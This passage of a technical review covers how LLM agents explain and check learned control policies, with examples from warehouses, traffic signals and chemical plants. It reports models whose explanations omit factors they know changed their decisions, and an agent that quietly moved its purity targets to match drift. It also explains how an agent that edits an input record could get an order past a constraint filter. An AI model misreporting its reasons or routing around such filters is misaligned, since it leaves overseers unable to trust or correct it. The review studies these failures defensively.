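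Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, applied this kind of test to language models that explain their own decisions. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If the word "secretly" is added to the question, the model may instead answer that Jordan wanted the credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.

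An explanation can fail this test by leaving out a factor that changed the decision or by citing one that did not. The team used an existing score, which is the correlation, over many tests, between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of factors that mattered and appeared in the explanation, b the number that mattered but did not appear, c the number that appeared but did not matter, and d the number that did neither. Suppose a program makes ten changes to a policy's inputs and five of them alter the order. If the explanations mention four of those five and one of the others, the score is (4 × 4 − 1 × 1) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6. Mentioning every factor scores 0, as does mentioning none.

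The two small models scored near 0 before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a match between the factors that influenced an answer and the factors mentioned in its explanation raised the score to as much as 0.664. A different kind of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still left those factors out of their explanations, so a model can apparently have the relevant information without reporting it.

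Nobody in this experiment explained a separate system. The test should be easier to apply to a numerical policy, which has a short list of inputs that a program can change with little computation. But changing one input at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination, and an unusual combination may make a neural network behave in ways it never does on real orders.

### Analysis tools for the policy

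An LLM agent can run such tests itself if it has the right tools. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a standard process-control problem. Two pumps feed four connected water tanks, and a learned policy sets the pump voltages to keep the lower two tanks at their target levels. When a user types a question, one LLM agent picks an analysis tool and fills in its inputs, and another puts the result into words. Three more agents write, check and repair code for questions that need it.

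One tool estimates how much each input influenced the policy's proposed action. Another simulates what happens next and splits the predicted reward by objective and by time, which can show that the action trades a loss now for a gain later. The counterfactual tools replace the action, or the whole policy, and simulate the consequences.

The choice of tool affects what the manager learns. For the influence of each input, Kim and colleagues used a method based on Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It compares the current action with an average one. For a formula as simple as the warehouse's, the calculation is:

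contribution = weight × (current value − average value)

Both inputs have a weight of −1, since each extra unit on hand or in transit reduces the order by one. Suppose the warehouse has an average of 500 units on hand and 800 in transit, so its average order is 200. The contributions to today's order are then:

- Stock on hand: −1 × (300 − 500) = +200
- Stock in transit: −1 × (800 − 800) = 0

The method attributes the whole difference from the average order to low stock on hand. This is the correct reason that the order is 200 units larger than usual, but an explanation based on it would omit the one wrong figure. The counterfactual reveals that figure immediately if someone thinks to ask for it.

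Simulated outcomes can also give a manager false reassurance. A simulator that doesn't model lost shipments will predict a well-stocked warehouse after an order of 400, and the manager can be misled even if the agent reports that prediction accurately.

Users of the tank system can also ask about a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative". The agent converts the phrase into a number, α, and recalculates the series of actions:

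new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

An α below 1 makes the actions change more gradually, and an α above 1 exaggerates the changes. If the warehouse ordered 400 units last week and the policy now proposes 1,200, an α of 0.3 gives 400 + 0.3 × (1,200 − 400) = 640. The system then simulates the adjusted actions so that the user can compare the results. In one example, the water level in one tank briefly moved away from its new target before approaching it. Reversing the policy's behaviour reduced this effect in that tank but made it worse in the other and harmed control overall. An engineer could learn from this comparison why the policy allowed the brief movement away from the target.

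Kim and colleagues tested the choice of tool with 90 questions, repeated ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its prompt included a few labelled examples, and 96.6% of the time without them (the paper's introduction gives 96.7%). The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also filled in the tools' inputs correctly every time.

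These percentages measure whether a question reaches the right tool, not whether the resulting explanation is true. The team examined a few explanations and considered them accurate, but reported no scores for them and no trial with operators.

### Whether the agent describes the tool's output correctly

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLMs turn a tool's output into prose in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They used two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a spacecraft on a pad. For 15 situations in each task, they gave an LLM the state, the policy's action, a description of the physics, and a list showing how strongly each input had influenced the action.

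Human experts gave each explanation two scores, each from 0 to 2. *Soundness* measures whether the reasoning fits the physics and connects the action to the goal. *Fidelity* measures whether the explanation mentions the most influential inputs on the list. An unsound explanation gets 0 for fidelity, which is partly why the two scores were almost the same.

The team compared three ways of producing the explanations. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. In the tree-search method, the model criticises and rewrites its explanation over four rounds, scoring the drafts as it goes, and the program keeps the best one. Fine-tuning trains the model on 500 example explanations for each task, written by OpenAI's o1-preview and checked by people. These are the average soundness scores for the landing task:

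| Model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Small models benefited most from fine-tuning, while GPT-4o did slightly better with tree search. The two reasoning models were nearly perfect with an ordinary prompt. A current model would probably make few mistakes on tasks this simple, so the wording of the explanation is unlikely to be the main weakness in a system with only a few inputs.

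The scores have two limits that matter for approval. Fidelity compares the explanation with the list of influences, so an explanation can score well even if the list describes the policy badly. Soundness is scored on the assumption that the policy had a good reason. The scoring guide's example of an unsound explanation is that the spacecraft pushes left "to move away from the pad", which contradicts the goal. If a faulty policy did push the craft away from the pad, that explanation would be an accurate warning but would still score 0. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about explanations of bad proposals, which are the ones a reviewer most needs.

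Human scoring is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the landing explanations and took the majority vote. The vote matched the experts' soundness score in 76.3% of cases. This is only slightly better than giving every explanation full marks, which would have matched in 74.7% of cases because the experts gave full marks to 148 of the 198 explanations.

The language models recognised only 66% of the unsound explanations and one of the 12 that the experts rated partly sound. When the team added more explanations with deliberate errors, the models caught 76 of 95. They tended to give full marks to a fluent explanation with a few accurate statements, even if the rest was vague. Tree search may have made this worse, because the model that scored the drafts could add up to two points for fluency. An organisation that selects explanations by such scores could end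 up with better-written explanations that don't describe the policy any better.

### Putting a readable copy of the policy into words

Instead of analysing the policy directly, a developer can build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy and that people can read. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method has three steps:

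1. A program records what the policy does in many states and trains the tree to do the same. It also collects the policy's answers in states that the tree reaches by itself, so that the tree's small errors don't build up.
2. For the decision in question, the program follows the tree from the top to the action and writes down every question and answer on the way. This list is the *decision path*.
3. An LLM receives the decision path, a description of the task and a few examples, and writes the explanation.

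In the warehouse, the path might record that more than 700 units are in transit and fewer than 400 are on hand, and end in an order of 350 to 450 units. The LLM could then write that the order is small because a large shipment is on its way.

The method needs only a record of states and actions, so it works even for a supplier's policy that the company can't inspect. But the explanation describes the copy, so if two inputs usually rise and fall together, the tree may use one while the policy responds to the other. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanation isn't guaranteed to match the real decision process, and argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict where a robot will go next, but a manager deciding whether to spend $24,000 needs more, because the decision may depend on which input is wrong.

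The researchers tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for every move. One policy explored all the rooms before rescuing any victims. They selected moves that fit equally well with this policy and with one that rescued victims as soon as it found them.

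GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in 18 of 20 such cases when given the decision path. It never did so when given a sample of the policy's past states and actions instead, or when given no information about past behaviour. It assumed that a rescue team would put rescue first. A newer model might learn more from the sample, but any model with no record of the policy's behaviour would have to guess, and it would probably guess what a sensible policy would do.

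The decision path is also incomplete because it covers only the current decision. When the agent was about to reach a goal under the rescue policy, GPT-4 predicted the following move correctly in 40% of cases with the path-based explanation and in 75% with the one based on past behaviour. For a broader view, a reviewer could read a summary of the whole policy. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write such summaries from records of 50 runs, and found that they agreed substantially with summaries by six reinforcement learning experts.

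### Whether explanations help people predict the policy

Zhang and colleagues then ran a study with 29 university students. Each participant watched an animation of an agent's moves in the search-and-rescue task and predicted the next one. The participant then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The explanations came from an LLM given the decision path, an LLM given samples of past behaviour, a template that listed the decision path, or a human expert.

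People predicted significantly better with the LLM's path-based explanations than with no explanation, the template, or the explanations based on past behaviour. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the paper's main text and appendix assign the odds ratios of 14.15, 18.14 and 4.01 to different comparisons. The ratio for the comparison with no explanation is 4.01 in the main text and 14.15 in the appendix. If someone would be right 20% of the time without an explanation, a ratio of 4.01 would raise that to about 50%, and a ratio of 14.15 to about 78%.

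The study found no significant difference between the path-based explanations and the expert's. The statistical test could use only the 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not, so this result is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

The results on false statements are more worrying for an approval system. The statements that participants marked as false did not significantly match those that really were false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements. The data are too imprecise to establish this, because the estimated odds ratio of 1.62 has a 95% range of roughly 0.26 to 10, based on its standard error, and that range includes both no detection and fairly good detection. Still, these results give a system designer no reason to rely on readers to catch invented facts.

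False statements also had no significant effect on how well people predicted the next move, so prediction is a poor test of whether every statement in an explanation is true. It is also an imperfect test of whether the explanation gives the right reasons. GPT-4 was given samples of past behaviour from a policy that followed a fixed patrol and ignored the victims. It predicted the next move correctly in about 65% of cases because it noticed the pattern of movement, but it never identified the reason for the move.

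Preferences were an even worse guide. Participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on past behaviour, although the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as equal or better, because it could have been true of a different agent. A company that asks managers to rate explanations may get similar answers.

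### Training the explainer to make the policy predictable

If a good explanation is one that lets readers work out what the policy did, a developer can train a language model to write such explanations. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the model a description of the situation but hid the policy's action so that the model couldn't simply restate it. Other language models read the situation and the explanation, then assigned a probability to each possible action. Each sentence's reward was the change it produced in the probability of the policy's actual action.

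In an invented example, a reader initially assigns a 20% probability to an order of 400 units. After the sentence "800 units are already on their way", it assigns 70%, so that sentence's reward is +0.50. After "customers like this product", the probability falls to 65%, so that sentence's reward is −0.05. The readers' probabilities are noisy, so the team trained another model on them to provide less noisy rewards.

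In tests on policies that control units in the video game StarCraft II, GPT-4o read the method's explanations and inferred the correct action from 76.4% of them. It did so for 58.2% of the explanations from an explainer trained only on written examples, and 64.0% from one trained directly on the readers' noisy probabilities. Some of the method's explanations still named the action, but hiding those words lowered its result only to 74.3%.

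Human readers also did well on a different task, in which 45 participants read explanations of answers to maths questions. They inferred the correct answer in 89.2% of cases, compared with 63.5% for the best alternative method tested. Whether people would understand the StarCraft policies equally well remains untested.

The training rewards explanations that make the policy's order easy to predict, which is close to rewarding faithfulness but not the same. For example, "The warehouse is about 400 units short" would make the order easy to predict without mentioning the 800 units in transit. An explainer that reads the supplier's email might also reason towards 1,200 units, and the training would penalise this because the policy orders 400. Over time, the explainer would learn to leave such emails out. That is correct for an account of the policy, but the manager would then need to hear about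 the email from another part of the system.

### Requiring a source for every claim

A developer can also restrict what the agent may claim. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system for doctors in which a learned policy uses ten facts about a patient, such as blood pressure, glucose and age, to choose one of five treatments. A *digital twin*, a computer model of the patient, predicts how the patient's condition will change. When a doctor asks a question, the system gathers the patient's data and history, selects and runs the relevant tools, and passes the results to a language model, which must cite them in its answer.

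The team tested the system only on simulated patients. They reported the policy's performance, the accuracy of the predictions and the speed of the system, but they reported no test of the explanations, so the citation rule is a promising design that has no supporting evidence yet.

The rule should at least make invented numbers easier to catch. A program could compare each cited value with the stored output and reject an answer containing a glucose reading that no tool returned. Stated causes are harder to check. If the warehouse agent writes that the policy ordered 400 units because demand had slowed to 95 a week, and cites the sales report, that figure may be correct, but the explanation is still unfaithful because the policy has no input for demand.

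The medical system could make the same mistake. Its automatic patient report explains the recommended treatment by emphasising the patient's most important abnormal measurements and comparing the expected results of the alternatives. Those measurements may not have determined the policy's choice, even though a doctor would find the explanation natural. Qin and colleagues calculated how much each input influenced their model overall, with glucose at 19.5% and blood pressure at 14.7%, but these figures can't explain the decision for a particular patient.

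When the agent claims that something caused the policy's proposal, it should cite a test of the policy rather than a record about the world. The warehouse agent could write, "The policy orders 400 units when 800 are in transit and 1,200 when none are." A program can verify both figures by running the policy again, however convincing the agent sounds. The manager can't learn from them that the shipment is lost, but can see that ordering 400 is right only if the 800 units arrive.

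## Checking for exceptions and enforcing hard limits

In the *exception check*, the LLM agent reads emails and reports to assess whether the policy's model still fits the situation. This can help a manager judge whether the 800 units in transit will arrive, which running the policy again can't show. A *constraint filter* is an ordinary program that compares the proposed action with stated limits, such as a budget or the size of the storage hall. It always produces the same result for the same action and data.

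Suppose the warehouse hall holds 2,000 units. Each check then catches a mistake that the other can let through:

| Proposed order | Exception check | Constraint filter |
|---|---|---|
| 400 units, although the shipment is lost | Catches it, if the agent reads the email | Passes it |
| 12,000 units, because the agent added a zero to 1,200 | May pass it, since the agent understood the situation | Blocks it |

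The order of 400 is below the spending limit, and the hall has room for 300 + 800 + 400 = 1,500 units.

The filter has to run after both the policy and the LLM agent, and it must be able to block either of them. A policy usually learns limits only through penalties in its reward, which make violations rarer but don't rule them out. Tu and colleagues' power-station policy still broke about 8% of its limits on the larger grid. An LLM agent can also propose something that breaks a limit stated in its prompt. If the filter checked only the policy's order, the agent could replace a permitted order of 400 with a forbidden one of 12,000. A filter that checked only the agent's changes would let through a forbidden order from the policy whenever the agent left it unchanged.

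A filter that finds a violation can reject the action, replace it with a fallback, or cut it to the nearest permitted value. Cutting works well for something like a pump speed but is risky for an order. The hall has room for another 2,000 − 300 − 800 = 900 units, so the filter would cut an order for 12,000 units to 900, turning an obvious typing error into a plausible order that nobody intended.

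### A language model that reviews traffic signals

*ILLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the exception check, built for a simulated road junction. Every five seconds, a policy trained with PPO chose which of four groups of traffic movements would get a green light. Its inputs were the speeds, queues and road occupancy on each approach, and its reward depended only on waiting time. GPT-4 then received the policy's choice, a written description of the traffic, and a list of approaching emergency vehicles, which were not among the policy's inputs. It judged whether the choice was reasonable, explained its judgment and gave the number of the final action. If three attempts produced no readable answer, the system used the policy's choice.

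In one of the team's examples, the policy gave the green light to the lanes with more vehicles while an emergency vehicle waited elsewhere, and GPT-4 switched the light to let it through. In another, the data for one approach was lost on the way to the controller. The policy chose two movements whose lanes were only 6.9% and 17.5% full. GPT-4 pointed out the missing reading and gave the green light to a movement with 21 waiting vehicles.

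Average waiting time was 11.9% lower than with ADLight, an earlier PPO policy, and 17.5% lower when the simulation dropped a fifth of the data and added noise to the rest. The comparison did not include the team's own policy without GPT-4, so it is unclear how much GPT-4's review contributed. Under normal conditions, emergency vehicles waited about 13% longer with GPT-4's review than with EMVLight, a policy designed with them in mind, although ordinary traffic waited less.

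The team also tested shorter prompts. With the simplest one, GPT-4 recognised the emergency vehicle but could not work out which green light it needed. When the prompt added a sequence of reasoning steps, GPT-4 acknowledged the vehicle but still favoured the busiest lanes. It gave the vehicle priority only with the full prompt, which stated that emergency vehicles go first. So someone had to anticipate emergency vehicles, and a programmer who has done that can write an ordinary rule for them. A current model would probably need less help with such a familiar case. The stronger reason to use a language model is to handle exceptions that nobody listed, which these examples don't test.

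Lost data has a similar complication. In the worked example, the missing reading appeared as −1, an impossible value that any program could check for. But the formula that Pang and colleagues give for lost data replaces the reading with 0, which looks like an empty road. Wrong values are much harder to detect when they look normal, as with the warehouse's record of 800 units in transit.

Pang and colleagues do not describe a separate constraint filter. GPT-4's choice went directly to the traffic lights, which was tolerable in a simulation where every available action was a valid combination of green lights.

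### A filter behind the language model

*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) adds the missing filter. The design is useful, but the reported results are not evidence that it works, because the results section describes them as illustrative figures to be replaced with real simulation outputs. The abstract nevertheless presents them as findings.

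The optimiser here uses a neural network to forecast queues and waiting times for the next 60 seconds. It then uses a formula, rather than a reinforcement learning policy, to pick the green light that serves the most predicted demand. The LLM can accept, reject or adjust this choice. Its answer must follow a fixed format with fields for the action, its duration, a diagnosis of the traffic, a risk level and an explanation. The answer also states whether the LLM considers the action safe, but the filter makes its own check before anything reaches the lights.

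The filter's limits include a green light of 10 to 45 seconds, a yellow light of 3 seconds, and rules for pedestrians and emergency vehicles. In Shi's example, the north–south light has been green for 25 seconds and queues there are growing. The LLM accepts the proposal to extend it and recommends 10 more seconds, for a total of 35. If it had recommended 30 more, the total would have been 55, and the filter would have cut the extension to 20.

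When the LLM's recommendation breaks a limit, the filter can also fall back on the optimiser's original choice. An answer in the wrong format leads to the same fallback. Shi's description doesn't make clear whether the original choice is then checked. It needs to be, because it could also break a limit.

To save computing time, Shi's system consults the LLM only when queues or waiting times rise quickly, or when the optimiser's two best options have nearly equal scores. This is sensible for sudden congestion, but it means the LLM looks for exceptions only when numerical measures trigger it. Under the same rule, the warehouse agent might never open the supplier's email, because neither the stock figures nor the policy's order would look unusual that morning.

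### Simulating each proposal before it takes effect

A program can directly compare the duration of a green light with its 45-second limit. But many limits concern what happens later. In a chemical plant, whether a new setting is safe depends on the state of the plant half an hour from now. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a gate that uses simulation to check whether a new setting is safe.

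The plant was a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates two liquids by boiling them. The liquid leaving the top should contain 99% of the lighter substance, and the liquid leaving the bottom only 1%. These are hard to control together because a correction at one end disturbs the other. Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who sets the purity targets | What adjusts the flows |
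|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Nobody, they stay at 99% and 1% | PID controllers, which react to present and past errors |
| Predictive control | Nobody, they stay at 99% and 1% | A controller that plans ahead with a linear model of the column |
| Agent | An LLM, every five minutes | The predictive controller |
| Gated agent | An LLM, if the gate accepts its proposal | The predictive controller |

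The study has no reinforcement learning policy and no reviewer. It also reverses the usual order, since the language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) makes the proposal and the numerical controller carries it out. A simple program first rejects impossible targets, such as a lower purity at the top than at the bottom. The gate then handles each remaining proposal in four steps:

1. It copies the current state of the column.
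2. It simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets, on the assumption that the incoming liquid stays as it is now.
3. It compares the simulated path with nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and equipment settings, and calculates the margin for each.
4. If the path stays within every limit, the proposal takes effect. Otherwise the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted, and records the rejected proposal, the broken limit and all nine margins.

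The gate also blocks a proposal if the simulation fails to run. Its decisions are repeatable, unlike an LLM's judgment, and an engineer can see which limit a rejected proposal violated and by how much.

### Why predictive control stays the default

The score adds up the distance from the correct purities over time, so a column that is off by 0.01 for 50 minutes scores 0.5, and lower is better. At the column's normal operating point, Rosenthal changed the amount or composition of the incoming liquid and measured the error over an hour:

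| Change in the incoming liquid | Basic control | Predictive control | Agent | Gated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more of it | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | Similar to agent |
| 20% less of it | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| 10% more of the light substance | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10% less of the light substance | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

Small differences between these columns mean little. In the last three rows, the gate rejected every proposal after the first and held the standard targets, so the gated agent was effectively the predictive controller with fixed targets. Its scores should match the predictive column but don't, which suggests that the reference runs used different controller settings. The large gaps in the first two rows are more informative and show that predictive control clearly outperformed the agent there.

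Rosenthal then compared predictive control with the ungated agent at 16 other operating points, on two tasks. One was to bring the column to the correct purities from settings meant for different conditions. The other was to hold those purities after a disturbance. The figures are 95th percentiles, the error that only the worst 5% of runs exceeded:

| Task | Predictive control | Agent |
|---|---|---|
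| Reach the correct purities | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Hold them after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The agent did much better at reaching the target but about ten times worse at holding it. The predictive controller relies on a linear model that is accurate only near one operating point. An LLM that moves the targets can help when the system is far from that point and the controller's calculations are wrong, but its changes mostly do harm when the system is close to the point and there is little to improve.

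Rosenthal therefore recommends predictive control as the default. The system would use the LLM only when the linear model no longer fits or the column has to move to distant conditions, and every LLM proposal would still have to pass the gate. In effect, a programmed exception check would determine when the LLM can take part. Rosenthal did not test this combination.

The evidence against using the agent for routine control is fairly strong. With a second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, the agent again held the purities less well, but by a factor of about two instead of ten. When the agent worked through the basic controllers instead of the predictive one, it did worse after all four disturbances than those controllers did with fixed targets. With 20% more incoming liquid, for example, the error was 1.020 with the agent and 0.331 with fixed targets.

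The evidence that the agent is better at reaching the target is weaker. About 416 of its 800 runs on that task failed, so the advantage may come partly from the completed runs being easier. Rosenthal applies this caution to the second model, which completed only 33 of 800 runs, but not to the first. The study also did not test a predictive controller with a nonlinear model, and such a controller might remove much of the agent's advantage.

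### What the gate stopped

In the most serious failure, the agent lost track of its goal. At one operating point, the purities began to drift after a 20% increase in incoming liquid. In 6 of 10 runs, the ungated agent treated the drifting values as the new specification and moved its targets to match them. In one of these runs, the light substance at the bottom reached 69% instead of 1%.

With the gate, the median error in this situation fell from 6.40 to 0.486, and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.774. But the gate never brought the column back to the correct purities within the hour. It accepted each early step away from the specification because the step was small and the simulation showed no violation in the next 30 minutes. When a proposal finally failed, the gate substituted the last accepted targets, which had already drifted.

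Adding one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt worked better, reducing the number of drifting runs from 6 in 10 to none and the median error to 0.126. The gate is still needed because nobody can write an instruction against a failure they haven't seen yet. However, the result shows that a gate that tests one proposal at a time can miss gradual drift. Limiting the total distance from the original specification would probably catch drift earlier than comparing each proposal with the last accepted value.

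Across the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the target for the top purity was the same as the upper safety limit, 99%. After most disturbances, the controller settled above its target by at most 0.0006, and the gate counted this as a violation. At one otherwise well-behaved operating point, the first proposal failed for this reason in all 50 runs. Every run ended there because there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on.

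Rosenthal counts 318 of the 590 blocks as useful because they replaced a harmful proposal with the correct specification. Another 221 replaced the correct specification with itself, and 51 ended the run. The useful blocks are less impressive than they sound because, where the controller was already settling above the limit, the gate would probably have rejected a good proposal too. The result improved in those cases because the substitute happened to be good.

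A warehouse could have the same problem. If the hall held exactly 1,500 units and the stock target was also 1,500, one slow day of sales would leave the forecast a few units over the limit, and the filter would block good orders. The simplest remedy, which Rosenthal puts first, is to set the target below the limit by at least the usual overshoot. The system also needs a fallback action that works before it has accepted anything.

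### What a simulator can approve

Automated approval by a gate like this is fast and consistent, and it may be the only practical kind when a decision is needed every five minutes. But passing Rosenthal's gate shows only that a proposal will respect nine limits for 30 minutes, provided that the incoming liquid doesn't change and the simulation behaves like the column.

The gate used a copy of the same simulation that stood in for the column, so the accuracy of the gate's simulation was not in question. A real column with worn valves and faulty sensors would differ from the simulation. Rosenthal reports that the gate caught 100% of unsafe proposals, but warns that this is true by construction, because the gate's own simulation determined which proposals counted as unsafe.

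Power grids offer a clear example of a model that leaves something out. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, had a language model propose which extra power lines to disconnect after a utility shuts some down to prevent wildfires. Programs check in stages that each plan is in the right format, that the lines are available, and that it disconnects no more than three. They then run a simplified calculation of the power flows, known as the DC model. If no plan passes, the system does nothing.

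The DC model is quick to solve but ignores voltage, which the slower AC power flow calculation includes. In half of the test scenarios, the AC calculation could not find a working solution for the plan from an untrained language model. Training the language model to imitate the best plans under the DC calculation cut these failures to single digits, but not to zero. Chehade and Zhu treat the AC calculation as an optional last stage of the check, but a gate that omits it cannot detect voltage problems.

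A simulator can also lack the fault that a plan is meant to fix. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to plan recoveries from faults such as a clogged pipe or a stuck cooling valve in two simulated plants. A digital copy of the plant runs each plan with the fault included. A rule-based program then approves the plan or returns it with a list of the checks it failed, and a safety system takes over if no acceptable plan arrives in time. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the copy can test plans only against faults someone has already modelled.

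Returning a rejected plan with reasons often helps. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run and succeeded in all ten. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and none of its runs that needed correction succeeded after feedback. Repeated attempts also carry a risk if the simulator has an error, because the agent may eventually find a plan that passes only because of that error. This experiment could not have shown that risk.

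It is risky for the warehouse's gate to check orders with the same simulator that trained the policy. If shipments always arrive in that simulator, the gate will approve the order of 400. A better gate would run the order a second time without the shipment's 800 units. The second run would show 700 units in stock instead of 1,500, though neither run can show whether the shipment is lost.

### How the exception check fails

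An exception check can raise an alarm about nothing. Ordinary demand varies, and an LLM can take one busy week for a lasting change, as some did in the InventoryBench tests. A statistical threshold helps to control this. Vyas and colleagues' reactor, for example, has alarm limits based partly on three standard deviations from normal operation. If readings follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of ordinary readings fall outside such limits. A warehouse that checked 200 products a day would then get a false alarm about every second day:

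200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day

With a threshold of two standard deviations, the share is 4.55%, or about nine false alarms a day. But a higher threshold misses more real changes. If a product normally sells 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 20, a week with 150 sales is 2.5 standard deviations above average, so only the lower threshold would flag it.

A missed exception is harder to notice because the agent raises no alert. No threshold on the stock figures would have flagged the lost shipment on the first morning. An agent without the email could suspect the loss only once the delivery was overdue. A company can find out how often its agent misses exceptions only by testing it on cases with known answers.

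The agent can also override a correct action. In one of Vyas and colleagues' plants, a four-tank mixing unit, the normal sequence could continue despite a faulty sensor, but GPT-4o-mini often sent the liquid through a bypass. Only 64.6% of its planning decisions were correct in this scenario, and 4 of 10 runs failed. The newer GPT-4.1-mini made no such mistakes. This kind of error is persuasive because a bypass is a reasonable response to a fault in general. One safeguard is to let the agent override the policy only if it names the wrong or missing input and cites the evidence.

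The text the agent relies on may be wrong, out of date or planted by someone trying to influence the decision, so no single message should be enough to change a record or trigger a purchase.

### Checking the supplier's message

When the supplier's email arrives, the agent should first match it to a shipment in the company's records. If the email concerns an order that arrived last month, there is no exception. If it matches the 800 units in transit, the agent runs the policy with and without them, and the large change in the policy's order shows that the message is worth confirming.

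The confirmation should come from a record that doesn't depend on the supplier's email, such as the carrier's tracking data. A page on the supplier's website adds little, because the same mistaken employee may have written both. If someone phones the supplier, they should use the number already on file, not one from the email.

An invented calculation shows how much a second record can help. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 emails reporting a loss are correct. The tracking data shows no movement for 95% of the shipments that are really lost, and for 10% of those that are still on their way:

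| | Really lost | Still on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shows no movement | 855 | 10 |
| Tracking shows movement | 45 | 90 |

The email alone gave a 90% chance that the shipment is lost. If the tracking data shows no movement, the chance rises to about 99% (855 of 865 cases). If it shows movement, the chance falls to 33% (45 of 135 cases). These figures assume that the supplier and the carrier make mistakes independently, so the tracking data would be a much weaker check if the carrier copied its status from the supplier.

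The second record also determines what the constraint filter should allow. If the 800 units are counted as lost, an order of 1,200 brings the stock to 1,500, which fits in the hall. If they are still counted as in transit, the total is 300 + 800 + 1,200 = 2,300, which is 300 more than the hall can hold (ignoring sales in the meantime). An agent that can set the in-transit figure to zero based on an email can therefore get the larger order past the filter without changing the limit. To prevent this, the filter should read a record that the agent can't edit, and that record should change only after the tracking data or a person has confirmed the loss.

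Until then, the warehouse can order at most 900 units without risking an overfull hall. If the shipment is lost, that leaves 1,200 in stock, which is 300 below target but much better than the 700 that the policy's original order would leave. Even 900 units cost $18,000, which is over the spending limit, so the order goes to the manager either way. The manager needs to know whether the carrier has answered.

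## Deciding which proposals go to a person

The warehouse's spending limit doesn't flag the mistaken 400-unit order because it is based only on the amount spent. A better escalation rule would also depend on how likely a proposal is to be wrong, how much the mistake would cost, and whether the manager would notice it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the system can either execute a proposal immediately or send it to a reviewer first. Comparing the two takes six quantities:

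- p is the probability that the proposal is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong proposal takes effect.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake.
- B is the cost of one such rejection.

Without a review, the expected cost is pL. With one, the company always pays c. It also bears the loss L when the reviewer misses a wrong proposal, and the cost B when the reviewer rejects a correct one. The review is therefore the cheaper choice when:

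pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives the escalation rule:

escalate if p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, (c + fB) / (dL + fB).

In the warehouse, a shortage of 800 units at a lost profit of $7.50 each makes L $6,000. Suppose the manager catches 60% of wrong orders, a review costs $25, and the manager wrongly rejects 5% of good orders at a cost of $500 each:

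(25 + 0.05 × 500) / (0.6 × 6,000 + 0.05 × 500) = 50 / 3,625 ≈ 1.4%

An order is worth checking if it has at least a 1-in-70 (about 1.4%) chance of being wrong. Even if the tracking data contradicts the supplier's email, the 400-unit order has a 33% chance of being wrong by the earlier figures, far above the threshold. If the tracking data supports the email, the corrected order of 1,200 units would have only a 1.2% chance of being wrong. At the same costs, that risk would not justify a review, but the spending limit would still require one.

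The break-even probability depends heavily on the other figures:

| Change to the example | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| The loss is $60,000 | 0.14% |
| The loss is $600 | 13% |
| A review costs $100 | 3.4% |
| The reviewer catches 20% of wrong orders | 4.1% |

The rule assumes that catching a mistake avoids the whole loss, that waiting for the review does no harm, and that the reviewer always has time. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $600,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $6,000, so a company that could not survive the larger loss should escalate at a lower expected loss. The calculation doesn't apply where a law or licence requires a person's approval.

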